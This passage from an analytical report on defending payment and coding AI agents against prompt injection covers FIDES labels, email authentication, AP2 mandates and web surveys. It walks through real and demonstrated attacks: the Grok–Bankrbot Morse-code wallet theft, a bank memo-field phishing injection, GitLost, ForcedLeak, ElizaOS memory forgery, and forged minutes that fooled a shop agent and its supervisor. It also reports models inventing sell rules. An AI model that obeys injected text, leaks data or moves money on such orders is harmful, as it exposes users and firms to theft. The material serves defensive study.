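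Someone with enough capital might set off such a wave deliberately, by buying a token first and then selling it to the agents that follow. The market data would be authentic because the purchases really happened, so even a trading agent's authenticated price feed is partly under the control of anyone who can trade. Barton and colleagues did not test this attack, and the 2.3% fee on every trade would have made it more expensive.

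Clean inputs did not guarantee sensible decisions either. In tests before the launch, 57% of the agents' sell decisions cited rules the model had made up. Rewording the prompt reduced the share to 3%.

### Microsoft's labels

GitHub's gateway deletes text from untrusted authors. Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, keeps the text and restricts what it can lead to. The framework includes a version of the research system FIDES. Microsoft calls this version experimental and offers it only for Python. By default, it hides untrusted text from the main model, as the research version does. Each item has an integrity label, "trusted" or "untrusted", and a confidentiality label, "public", "private" or, for the most sensitive data, "user identity". When the software combines several items, the result takes the strictest label of each kind.

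For the bill-paying agent, the developer would mark the payment tool as closed to untrusted material. If the main model read the cleaning invoice directly and then proposed a transfer, the software would refuse the transfer or ask a person to approve it.

The protection depends on developers labelling their sources and marking their dangerous tools. Narisetty and colleagues criticised the deployed version of FIDES for treating unlabelled material as trusted. According to Microsoft's guide, an item without a label does count as trusted, but the output of a tool that declares nothing counts by default as untrusted. The guide is not entirely clear, because another passage gives such output the combined label of the tool's inputs. Developers would do best to label every source rather than rely on any of these rules.

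The default for confidentiality is more permissive. Unlabelled output counts as public, so if a developer forgets to label a tool that reads bank statements, the confidentiality check won't stop the agent from posting their contents.

Microsoft also lists practical drawbacks. If the main model reads an untrusted item directly, the rest of the run is normally treated as untrusted too, which causes the false alarms expected from taking the union of labels. A person who has to approve a blocked action sees the tool's name and the label that caused the block, which doesn't help a clerk judge whether an account number is correct. A trial mode logs the actions the system would have blocked but lets them through, so a company can count false alarms before it turns enforcement on. Microsoft's guide includes no false-alarm counts and no data on real attacks.

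Microsoft's examples of untrusted material include email, regardless of who sent it. A developer could instead label each message separately and treat mail from known suppliers as trusted. Whether that is wise depends on what the mail system can establish about a sender.

### What email authentication proves

Three widely used standards let a receiving mail server check where a message came from. All three rely on the domain name system, the internet's public directory, where only a domain's owner can publish its records.

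- **SPF** (Sender Policy Framework). The domain's owner publishes a list of servers that may send its mail. The receiving server checks whether the sending server is on the list. The domain it looks up is the technical return address, which the reader normally doesn't see.
- **DKIM** (DomainKeys Identified Mail). The sending domain signs the body of the message and some of its headers. The receiving server checks the signature against a public key in the directory.
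- **DMARC** (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance). The domain in the visible "From" address must match one that has passed SPF or DKIM. The domain's owner also publishes what receivers should do with messages that fail: deliver, quarantine or reject them.

If a thief sends the fake cleaning invoice from his own server under the contractor's real address, the email fails DMARC. It may still reach the inbox, because many domain owners ask receiving servers only to report failures, not to block them. The agent's source filter therefore has to enforce the DMARC result itself.

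The thief can register a domain that differs from the contractor's by one letter, set up all three standards for it, and pass every check. The filter must therefore compare the sender's full address with the one in the supplier's record and ignore the display name. The standards authenticate a domain, not a person. At a large webmail provider, millions of customers share one domain, and DMARC relies on the provider to stop them from writing under each other's addresses. Mail from a hijacked mailbox also passes.

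Some genuine mail fails SPF or DKIM checks. An automatic forwarding server is usually not on the original sender's SPF list, and a mailing list that adds a footer changes the text covered by the DKIM signature. A strict filter would hold such messages back, and a clerk would have to release them.

The receiving server writes its authentication result into the message's headers, where a sender can also add a forged one. The software around the agent must accept only the result from the company's own server and should keep it outside the model, as ROPE does with its stamps. With all this in place, the thief has to take over the contractor's mailbox or domain. A patient thief might manage that, so a change of bank details still needs a phone call.

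### Signed purchases in Google's AP2

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses signatures for a different purpose, to show that a user authorised a particular purchase. Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, describe version 0.2, which Google released in April 2026. If the user is present, a purchase goes as follows:

1. The shopping agent talks to the merchant and fills a cart. The merchant signs the cart.
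2. Software puts a hash of the signed cart into two documents, called mandates. The Checkout Mandate is for the merchant and the Payment Mandate for the companies that handle the payment.
3. A display that no language model controls shows the purchase to the user. If the user agrees, the software signs both mandates.
4. The user's wallet provider checks the Payment Mandate and issues a payment token. The merchant checks the Checkout Mandate against the cart it signed and collects the money.

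If anyone changes an item or a price after step 3, the hashes no longer match and the purchase fails. A user who won't be present can sign "open" mandates beforehand, which set limits such as a list of allowed payees and a range of amounts. The agent later signs the final mandates with its own key, and the merchant and the wallet provider check that those mandates fall within the limits. For the bill-paying agent, a list of allowed payees would stop a transfer to an unknown account.

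None of this covers what the agent read before it filled the cart. AP2's designers accept this gap. Their security document, quoted in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026), calls preventing prompt injection "infeasible" and relies on the limits in the mandates to contain the damage.

Researchers have attacked this gap several times. Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026), in *Whispers of Wealth*, built a shopping agent on the protocol and put an instruction in one product's description. The agent ranked that product first in all 10 trials, and in 6 of them the choice clearly contradicted the user's wishes. In a second attack, a malicious user got the agent to reveal another customer's data in 2 of 10 trials. The test used one model and one request, for basketball shoes, so it shows that the attacks can work but is weak evidence of how often they do.

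Louck and colleagues, who also studied false claims about software packages, ran a larger test on Google's sample agent for version 0.2. In this test, the user is honest and the attacker is a merchant with a verified identity.

| Text in the product description | Effect | Success rate | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| An instruction to look up another customer's payment methods | The agent retrieves them | 90% | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
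| An instruction to change the cart | The signed cart contains an extra item or a wrong price or total | 56% | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
| A false fact, such as that the cheaper product is discontinued | The agent recommends the more expensive product | 73.3% | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |

These models are small and cheap, but Google's samples use them or will move to them. The researchers refined the wording against the undefended agent before measuring the final rates. The third figure counts recommendations, so the user could still have noticed the price and declined.

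The false fact is nonetheless the most troubling of the three for a source filter, because the merchant is genuine, the description contains no command, and the cart matches what the merchant displayed. The false fact also worked to some extent on all 17 Google models tested, although it succeeded only 1.2% of the time on one model from another company.

Part of the weakness comes from how Google set up the sample. The agent for users who are present leaves the mandates' limits empty, and the software treats an empty list as no limit. The sample for absent users sets allowed payees and an amount range. Even limits like these would not cover the lookup of payment methods, because it happens before there is a cart or a mandate to check.

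Louck and colleagues propose two checks that don't require judging the merchant's text. First, when the agent requests a customer's payment methods, the wallet takes the customer's identity from the login, not from the agent. Second, software records the prices of the products the agent displays and later rejects a cart whose items, prices or total don't match that record. In the researchers' own tests, the checks blocked the attacks they were designed for and raised no false alarms.

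The software's only defense against the false fact is to ask the user to confirm before the agent picks the more expensive of two products that fit the request. It does not ask if the user has already set a budget, so a false fact can still lead to a worse purchase within that budget.

Aviv and colleagues listed 48 threats to AP2 and rated eight as high-risk in at least one type of setup. They demonstrated all eight on their own testbed because they could find no complete public deployment of the protocol. The published attacks on AP2 therefore show that a manipulated purchase can carry valid signatures, but not that anyone has lost money this way.

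### Injections on the live web

Researchers have also looked for prompt injections outside of tests. In April 2026, Google published a search of Common Crawl, a public archive that copies two to three billion web pages a month. Software searched for phrases typical of injections, a Gemini model classified each passage as a real injection or something else, such as an article about injections, and people reviewed the results.

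Most of what Google found was harmless or self-serving. Some website owners played pranks, such as making an assistant change its tone. Others tried to get their business recommended or to keep AI systems off their site. A few pages tried to steal data or delete a visitor's files, but these looked like experiments and used none of the advanced methods that researchers have published. Malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no absolute numbers, so the increase may be from a very small base. The archive also leaves out most social media.

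Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses in the October 2025 archive for 3,963 known phrases and checked the matches. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, about one page in 124,000. The pages belonged to 285 of nearly 25 million hosts.

Website operators wrote 80.6% of these injections, often to protect their content from AI companies. More than half of the operators' injections were in technical headers, which an agent may never pass to its model. Outsiders wrote the rest, in job advertisements, product listings, comments and similar places. For about one injection in five, a source filter would therefore need to identify who wrote the passage as well as who runs the site.

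Adding two other data sources brought the total to 15,387. Among these, Khodayari and colleagues found 8,894 attempts to disrupt AI systems, mostly by making them produce nonsense, and 1,521 attempts to improve someone's reputation. Only 13 were attempts to extract data. None of their categories covers payments.

They then tested the injections by having 13 models summarise web pages in 5,200 trials. The models complied in at most 8% of trials, with the highest rates among smaller models that received the page as plain text. When the page kept its structure, such as headings and tags, compliance was between 0.2% and 1.1%. The agents had no payment tools, so "compliance" mostly means a spoiled summary.

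Both searches looked for phrases known from earlier injections, such as an order to ignore previous instructions, so they would miss attacks that read like ordinary business messages. Those attacks succeeded most in competitions. The counts are therefore better evidence of how often crude injections occur than of how often dangerous ones do.

Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes a website, found in July 2026, that posed as the documentation of a Python library and asked agents for money. Its makers had filled it with keywords so that an agent searching for help with a coding problem would find it. Text outside the visible area of the page, and in data meant for search engines, presented a $3 licence key as the solution to an error. An agent could pay by card or send about 0.0012 ETH to a fixed wallet, and would receive a fake key. Ten code repositories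 by the same person or group linked to similar websites.

Zscaler sent a test agent to the page, running it on 26 models in turn. The agent paid with four of them: two Llama models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. It had no spending limit and used no real money, so the test shows which models the page could deceive under permissive conditions.

A payment limit might not have helped much. Zscaler's Amit Banker told SC Media that the attackers may have chosen such small sums to stay below agents' typical limits. Checking the payee would be more useful here than checking the amount, because no legitimate record would list this wallet.

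A second website imitated DeBank, a service that tracks cryptocurrency holdings, and hidden text described the fake as DeBank's official address. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each accepted the fake in one version of the test. When Zscaler also supplied the real DeBank site, none of the 26 models accepted the fake. Verified information about the real site thus helped the models reject the imitation, even though they still read the hostile text.

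Zscaler's report shows that someone is trying to get money from agents, but not that any agent outside the laboratory has paid. The wallet had received payments, but all were larger than the amount requested on the page, and Zscaler suspects they came from earlier frauds. There could still be victims, because card payments would not appear in the wallet. Human visitors could also see the site's payment options, so even a payment of the requested amount would not prove that an agent had made it.

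The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, attributes unauthorised payments and financial losses to the two campaigns. Zscaler documented no such payments or losses. To show that the campaigns caused a loss, an investigator would need both a payment and the log of the agent that made it.

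## Incidents in which agents lost money or took unauthorised actions

The theft from Grok's wallet in May 2026 is much better documented than any loss to the fake licence page, because the transfer is recorded on a public blockchain and the company whose software made it has explained how it happened.

### The Grok and Bankrbot theft

Bankr is a cryptocurrency service whose agent, Bankrbot, reads posts on the social network X and carries out requests addressed to it in ordinary sentences. Bankr creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with the agent. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* quotes a statement from Bankr that whoever controls the account controls the wallet. Grok, xAI's chatbot, which also answers people publicly on X, had one of these wallets. It held a large amount of DRB, a token that Grok had named a year earlier.

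CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* (2026) reconstructs the theft in four steps:

1. Grok's wallet held a membership token for Bankr Club, which gave it wider powers to transfer funds.
2. The attacker posted a message to Grok on X, reportedly in Morse code.
3. Grok translated the message and posted the result, which was a plain order to Bankrbot to send tokens.
4. Bankrbot executed the order and sent 3 billion DRB to the attacker's address.

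The attacker quickly moved the tokens to a second wallet, sold them and deleted the X account. John's *A Free NFT, a Vanishing Post, and $174K Gone From Grok's Wallet* values the tokens at about $174,000 at the time of the transfer. The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) gives a range of $150,000 to $200,000.

Bankr confirmed in a statement that a prompt injection made Grok issue the transfer instruction. The attacker's use of Morse code is less certain, because it is known only from other people's posts about the original post. The attacker deleted the original, and John says nobody recovered its text.

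Accounts also differ on the membership token. BeInCrypto and John say the attacker gave it to Grok's wallet, and *Encoded Prompt Injection* (Mehta, 2026) says Bankr's own account confirmed this. CryptoSlate says the attacker found the token already there, and The Insider, a Russian outlet that relies on CryptoSlate, repeats this. If the attacker did give it, a stranger could expand what the wallet could do without any action by Grok or xAI. This had happened before, in March 2025, when Grok's wallet lacked the tokens required to launch DRB and someone from Bankr's community sent them.

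Bankr's developer, who uses the name 0xDeployer, said that 80% of the money had been returned and that the rest would be discussed with DRB's community. That would leave a loss of about $35,000. A community group called the DRB Task Force rejected Bankr's account of the return, calling the case outright theft and saying the attacker offered the 80% only after people had obtained his personal details. Most of the money therefore came back more because the attacker was careless than because of any control on the agent.

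A sanitiser in front of Bankrbot would probably not have helped, because the text that reached Bankrbot was an ordinary transfer order, which it was built to carry out. A sanitiser in front of Grok would have had to decode the message and detect that the translated sentence could move money in another company's system.

Checking who sent the order would not have helped either, because it was a genuine reply from Grok's account, which had authority over the wallet under Bankr's rules. Strangers could largely decide what Grok posted, so a source filter would have had to exclude Grok's account altogether or identify who had prompted each reply.

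An action gate could also have limited the loss. CryptoSlate notes that Bankr's documentation describes read-only access and lists of approved recipients. After the theft, Bankr pointed owners to other controls, including a switch that stops Bankrbot from acting on replies on X. Owners have to turn these controls on, and according to 0xDeployer nobody at xAI administered Grok's wallet, so a safe default would have helped more than another optional control.

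### The missing block

0xDeployer said that an earlier version of Bankr's agent had ignored replies from Grok, to prevent one language model from passing an injection to another. The developers left this block out when they rewrote the agent. CryptoSlate and BeInCrypto report this admission, and reports from 2025 confirm that the block existed.

*The Bankr $DRB Surge* (Peaster, 2025) describes an incident that began on March 7, 2025, when an X user asked Grok to name a new token and Bankrbot launched it as DRB. Trading fees built up in Grok's wallet, and later the same day another user manipulated Grok into handing over about 4 ETH of them. Bankr then announced that it would stop responding to Grok to protect the fees.

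The Block's *Bankrbot ends Grok's unintentional token creation spree by disabling interactions on X* (2025) quotes Bankr's founder as saying that Grok "was not built to responsibly manage its own wallet". ForkLog's *Bankr Developers Disable Token Creation for Grok* cites The Block, so it isn't independent confirmation.

| Period | Bankr's block on Grok | Reported loss through Grok's replies |
|---|---|---|
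| March 7, 2025 | None yet | About 4 ETH |
| From March 2025 until the rewrite | In place | None |
| May 4, 2026 | Missing | 3 billion DRB, about $174,000 before recoveries |
| After the theft | Stronger block added | None confirmed |

This is a rare before-and-after case for a source filter, but it is weak statistical evidence. It concerns one wallet, and Bankr has not said when it released the rewritten agent, so the unprotected period could have been days or months. The rewrite may also have changed other things. The mechanism is better evidence than the timeline, because software that ignored every reply from Grok could not have executed this one, however the attacker had encoded the message.

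Blocking Grok's replies also stopped users from launching tokens through it. They had launched 17, and trading fees from those tokens had brought Grok's wallet more than half a million dollars. The existing tokens continued to earn fees.

Zealynx, a company that audits cryptocurrency software, says in *Indirect prompt injection* (2026) that Bankr deliberately turned the protection off. 0xDeployer's reported words instead describe an omission in a rewrite, which needs a different remedy. An automatic test that sent Bankrbot an order from Grok's account and checked that no money moved would have caught that omission before release.

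### Fourteen more wallets

On May 19, 2026, about two weeks after the theft, Bankr announced that an attacker had accessed 14 of its users' wallets. It suspended transactions and promised to reimburse all losses. The Merkle (2026) estimates the losses at $170,000 or more. According to Bitcoinist's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System* (2026), nobody has confirmed a total, and some users reported losing as much as $150,000 from a single wallet.

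There is little evidence that this was a second injection through Grok, although press reports generally describe it that way. The claim comes from a Chinese-language post by Yu Xian, a founder of the blockchain security company SlowMist, who said the attack appeared to target Grok and Bankrbot and cited a reply by the @bankrbot account. Bankr's agent answers users from that account, which the company also uses for announcements, so a language model may have written the reply.

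Other details point towards stolen keys. Bankr told the affected users to create new wallets on a clean device and check their computers for malware. One victim, the entrepreneur Austen Allred, saw no sign that anyone else had logged in to his Bankr account. The May 4 method doesn't explain the loss by itself. A reply from Grok could move money from Grok's wallet because Bankr linked that wallet to Grok's account, but it shouldn't have been able to move money from 14 other people's wallets. Bankr also said it had blocked Grok again after the first theft.

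Bankr has confirmed only that someone accessed 14 wallets. Until it publishes a technical account, this case is not evidence for or against filtering by source. If malware stole the keys, neither a source filter nor a sanitiser on the agent's input would have prevented the access.

### A bank transfer that carries a message

Blue41, a company that monitors AI agents, demonstrated a prompt injection against the assistant of an unnamed European bank. A researcher sent a customer a transfer of €0.01 or €0.02 (Blue41 gives both figures) with hostile text in the payment description. When the customer asked for an overview of recent transactions, the assistant read the hostile text along with the other transaction data.

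The assistant then showed the customer a phishing message that looked like a request from the bank to log in again. The assistant made no payment, and nobody lost money. A real customer might have been more likely to believe this message than a phishing email, because it appeared in the bank's own app and could refer to genuine transactions.

The bank's existing guardrails against injections missed this text because it read like transaction data and used none of the usual attack phrases. Withholding the description from the model, or reducing it to a fixed format, would have stopped the attack.

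Blue41 discussed several fixes with the bank, including sending fewer such fields to the model and restricting links in its answers. Blue41 says the fixes the bank chose worked when the two companies tested them, but it doesn't list them or give test results. It also sells the monitoring it recommends, though its first recommendation is to leave out any field the task doesn't require, which the bank can do without buying a product.

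### GitLost and GitHub's default filter

On July 6, 2026, Noma Security published GitLost, a demonstration attack on GitHub Agentic Workflows. According to InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026), the workflow started when someone assigned an issue (a bug report or request). The agent read the issue and answered in a public comment. It could also read the organisation's other projects, including private ones.

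MCP.Directory's *GitLost* (2026) describes a test in which researchers wrote an issue that posed as a note from a sales executive. The issue asked several routine questions, including one about a file in a private project. The agent, built on Claude Opus 4.6, answered them all and so published the file. Nobody lost anything, because the file held only a title and a short line of test text, and the researchers had assigned the issue themselves. But a company could not take back a real secret leaked this way once strangers had read it.

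The agent could not write to the private project, and its only public action was posting a comment, but these restrictions did not limit what the comment said. GitHub also has a model scan proposed output for signs of an attack. Noma reports that adding one linking word was enough to get the request past GitHub's safeguards. As in the competitions, the successful text looked like office correspondence, so a sanitiser would have had little to remove.

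GitHub's default filter should have removed the issue if a stranger wrote it, and the settings that MCP.Directory reprints from Noma's workflow do not lower the filter's minimum level. There are at least three ways the issue could still have reached the model:

- The researchers may have opened it from an account that belonged to the project. The filter would then have been right to admit it, and the test would not have represented an attack by a stranger.
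- The software may have copied the issue directly into the model's prompt. The filter checks what GitHub's tools return, so it would not have seen this copy.
- The value used when the workflow ran may have been lower. The compiled file refers to the minimum level by a variable name and doesn't show its value.

MCP.Directory lists the filter among the defences that GitLost bypassed, but it doesn't say which account opened the issue. GitLost therefore shows what an agent with these permissions may do after reading such an issue, but it doesn't establish that a stranger can get one past the default filter. Aident AI's *How to Secure GitHub Agentic Workflows Against Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a test that would settle this: posting a harmless message from an account below the required level, starting the workflow and checking whether the log records the message's removal.

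The default settings left another gap. Aident AI says that the setting for which projects an agent may read is "all" unless the developer lists them. The filter therefore restricted whose text the agent read, but not which projects it could open. Only the agent's access token restricted that, and the researchers had given it a token that covered the private project.

Several developers argued that this made GitLost the researchers' own mistake. *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (Expert Insights, 2026) also calls the workflow misconfigured. MCP.Directory replies that any demonstration has to set up the weakness it shows, and that some real organisations have probably granted equally broad access. Nobody has counted how many have. Noma's Sasi Levi stresses in *GitLost Flaw Lets Attackers Trick GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking Private Repos* that the agent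 had access the attacker lacked. Removing that access would have stopped this attack regardless of who wrote the issue.

Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited* describes an earlier demonstration of this route. In 2025, Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner used a public issue to get an agent to disclose information from its user's private projects. The Next Web's *GitLost* reports that Noma proposed a warning in GitHub's documentation, because no code change would remove the underlying problem, and that GitHub had not added the warning.

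### Text that reaches the agent's own files

Zealynx describes two other demonstrations in which outside text changed something the agent later relied on. In August 2025, Aim Labs disclosed an attack on Cursor, the AI code editor. An attacker posts a message in a public Slack channel, which a developer then asks Cursor to summarise. The message makes Cursor create a settings file containing the attacker's commands, and Cursor runs them on the developer's computer.

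Cursor's action gate required the user's approval before the agent edited this file, but not before the agent created it. The company fixed this in version 1.3.9. A gate that also covered file creation would have applied whoever wrote the Slack message, whereas a source filter would have helped only if it excluded that author.

In the other demonstration, researchers from Princeton and the Sentient Foundation tested ElizaOS, an open-source framework for agents that trade cryptocurrency. They sent an agent messages that imitated the format of its own stored history, and the agent saved them. When a different user later asked for a transfer, possibly on another platform, the agent found the false record and sent the money where the attacker wanted. Agents built with ElizaOS managed over $25 million at the time, though no money was stolen in this experiment.

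The ElizaOS researchers proposed signing each genuine memory record. Signatures would expose records forged outside the system, but if the agent signed whatever it saved, an attacker's text would also receive a valid signature. The signature therefore has to cover the name of the person who supplied the text.

### When the trusted source is the problem

AIXBT, an agent that comments on cryptocurrency markets on X, lost about 55 ETH (around $106,000) in March 2025. Its maintainer said an attacker had broken into the dashboard the operators used to control it and queued two replies. The agent then sent the money. By this account, the orders came through the operators' own channel, so the attacker did not need to fool the model with disguised text.

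A source filter would have let these orders through, and a sanitiser probably would have too. A second approval on a separate device might have stopped the transfer, if the attacker could not also reach that device through the dashboard. The operators, whose account is the main evidence for the cause, moved the agent to new servers and replaced its keys.

Attackers can also tamper with a model's replies before they reach the agent. Zealynx, citing a CoinDesk report from April 2026, says that researchers found 26 routers, which are services that pass traffic between an agent and its model, secretly adding malicious tool calls, and that one client's wallet lost $500,000. This account is second-hand and gives few details. If it is right, filtering the model's input would not have helped, because the router could insert a transfer that the model never proposed. The agent's software would need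 its own action gate, or a signature from the model's provider on each reply.

Lists of trusted addresses can go out of date. In September 2025, Noma demonstrated ForcedLeak, an attack on Agentforce, the agent system of the business software company Salesforce. The researchers put an injection in the description field of a public form that companies use to collect sales enquiries. When an employee later asked about the enquiry, the agent gathered customer data and sent it to a domain that Salesforce had approved. The domain had expired, and Noma had bought it for about five dollars.

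The outdated list in this incident controlled where data could go, but a list of senders whose email the agent may read has the same weakness. If the cleaning contractor closes and lets its domain lapse, a thief can buy the domain and send mail from the contractor's old address that passes SPF, DKIM and DMARC. A company therefore has to remove old suppliers from its sender list as carefully as it adds new ones.

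Excluding strangers' text would have stopped ForcedLeak at the first step, but the form exists to receive messages from strangers. Restricting the agent to fixed fields, such as a company name and a product from a list, would have kept it partly useful. Salesforce regained control of the domain and tightened its checks on outgoing addresses.

Real colleagues lied to the shop agent developed by Anthropic and Andon Labs. In Anthropic's office, staff talked it into giving discounts. In late 2025, the Wall Street Journal ran a version in its newsroom and invited journalists to test it. They persuaded the agent to give its stock away. When the developers added a second agent to supervise it, the journalists forged company documents, including minutes of a board meeting that had supposedly suspended the supervisor's powers. Both agents accepted the documents, and the shop ended more than $1,000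 in debt.

The journalists used their real Slack accounts, and the shop had to read customers' messages to do business. It lacked a rule that customers could order drinks but not set prices or suspend the manager. Ordinary software could have stored the prices and rejected changes from anyone but a designated person. The forged minutes would then have been labelled as coming from the journalist who uploaded them, whatever names they contained.

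### The cases compared

The last two columns are judgements based on how each attack worked. Nobody has rerun these incidents with the defences in place.

| Case | Kind | Loss | Would a source filter have stopped it? | Would a sanitiser have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok's wallet, March 2025 and May 2026 | Real losses | About 4 ETH, then $174,000, of which 80% reportedly came back | Yes, if it excluded Grok's replies | Unlikely |
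| 14 Bankr wallets | Real loss | At least $170,000, by press estimate | Unknown | Unknown |
| Bank assistant | Demonstration | None | Yes, if it withheld the description field | The bank's guardrails failed, but a fixed format would probably work |
| GitLost | Demonstration | None | Probably, if a stranger wrote the issue and the filter saw it | Unlikely |
| Cursor and Slack | Demonstration | None | Only if it excluded the message's author | Only if it recognised the attack |
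| ElizaOS | Demonstration | None | Yes, if the author's label stayed with the saved record | Possibly, by removing text that imitated stored history |
| AIXBT | Real loss | About $106,000 | No | Unlikely |
| Altered tool calls | Real loss, reported second-hand | $500,000 | No | No |
| ForcedLeak | Demonstration | None | Yes, but it would also block genuine enquiries | Yes, if it allowed only fixed fields |
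| Shop agent | Invited test with real goods | More than $1,000 | Only with rules on who may change prices | Unlikely |

### What case reports cannot show

These cases can't be used to estimate how often agents lose money or which defence fails least often, because public cases are mostly failures, whichever defence a company uses. While Bankr's block was working, Bankrbot ignored Grok's replies and there was nothing to report. Some of those replies may have contained attempted thefts, but no published count exists. The block was in the news again only after it was no longer in place. Similarly, there is nothing to report when a detector removes an injection from an email.

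Cryptocurrency thefts are probably overrepresented among known incidents because anyone can see the transfers. A company whose agent paid a fake invoice might record it as ordinary fraud, or not notice until the real contractor asked to be paid. Demonstrations are biased for a different reason: researchers publish the attacks that worked and often choose the agent's permissions themselves.

The stated cause of an incident usually comes from someone with a stake in it. Bankr said the injection behind the May 4 theft happened in Grok, although the theft depended just as much on a block missing from Bankr's own system. AIXBT's operators had reason to blame a break-in instead of their agent. Many of the other accounts come from companies that sell security products, and news sites often repeat one another, so several reports may rest on a single post.

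An agent can also lose money without any attack. John mentions that an OpenAI developer's bot misread a transfer request and sent all its tokens, worth $250,000, to a stranger. John attributes this to a coding error. On the blockchain, that transfer would look much like one caused by a successful injection. To tell them apart, an investigator needs the text the agent read, the source of each part of it, and the action the model proposed. In almost all of the cases above, the victims have not published these records.
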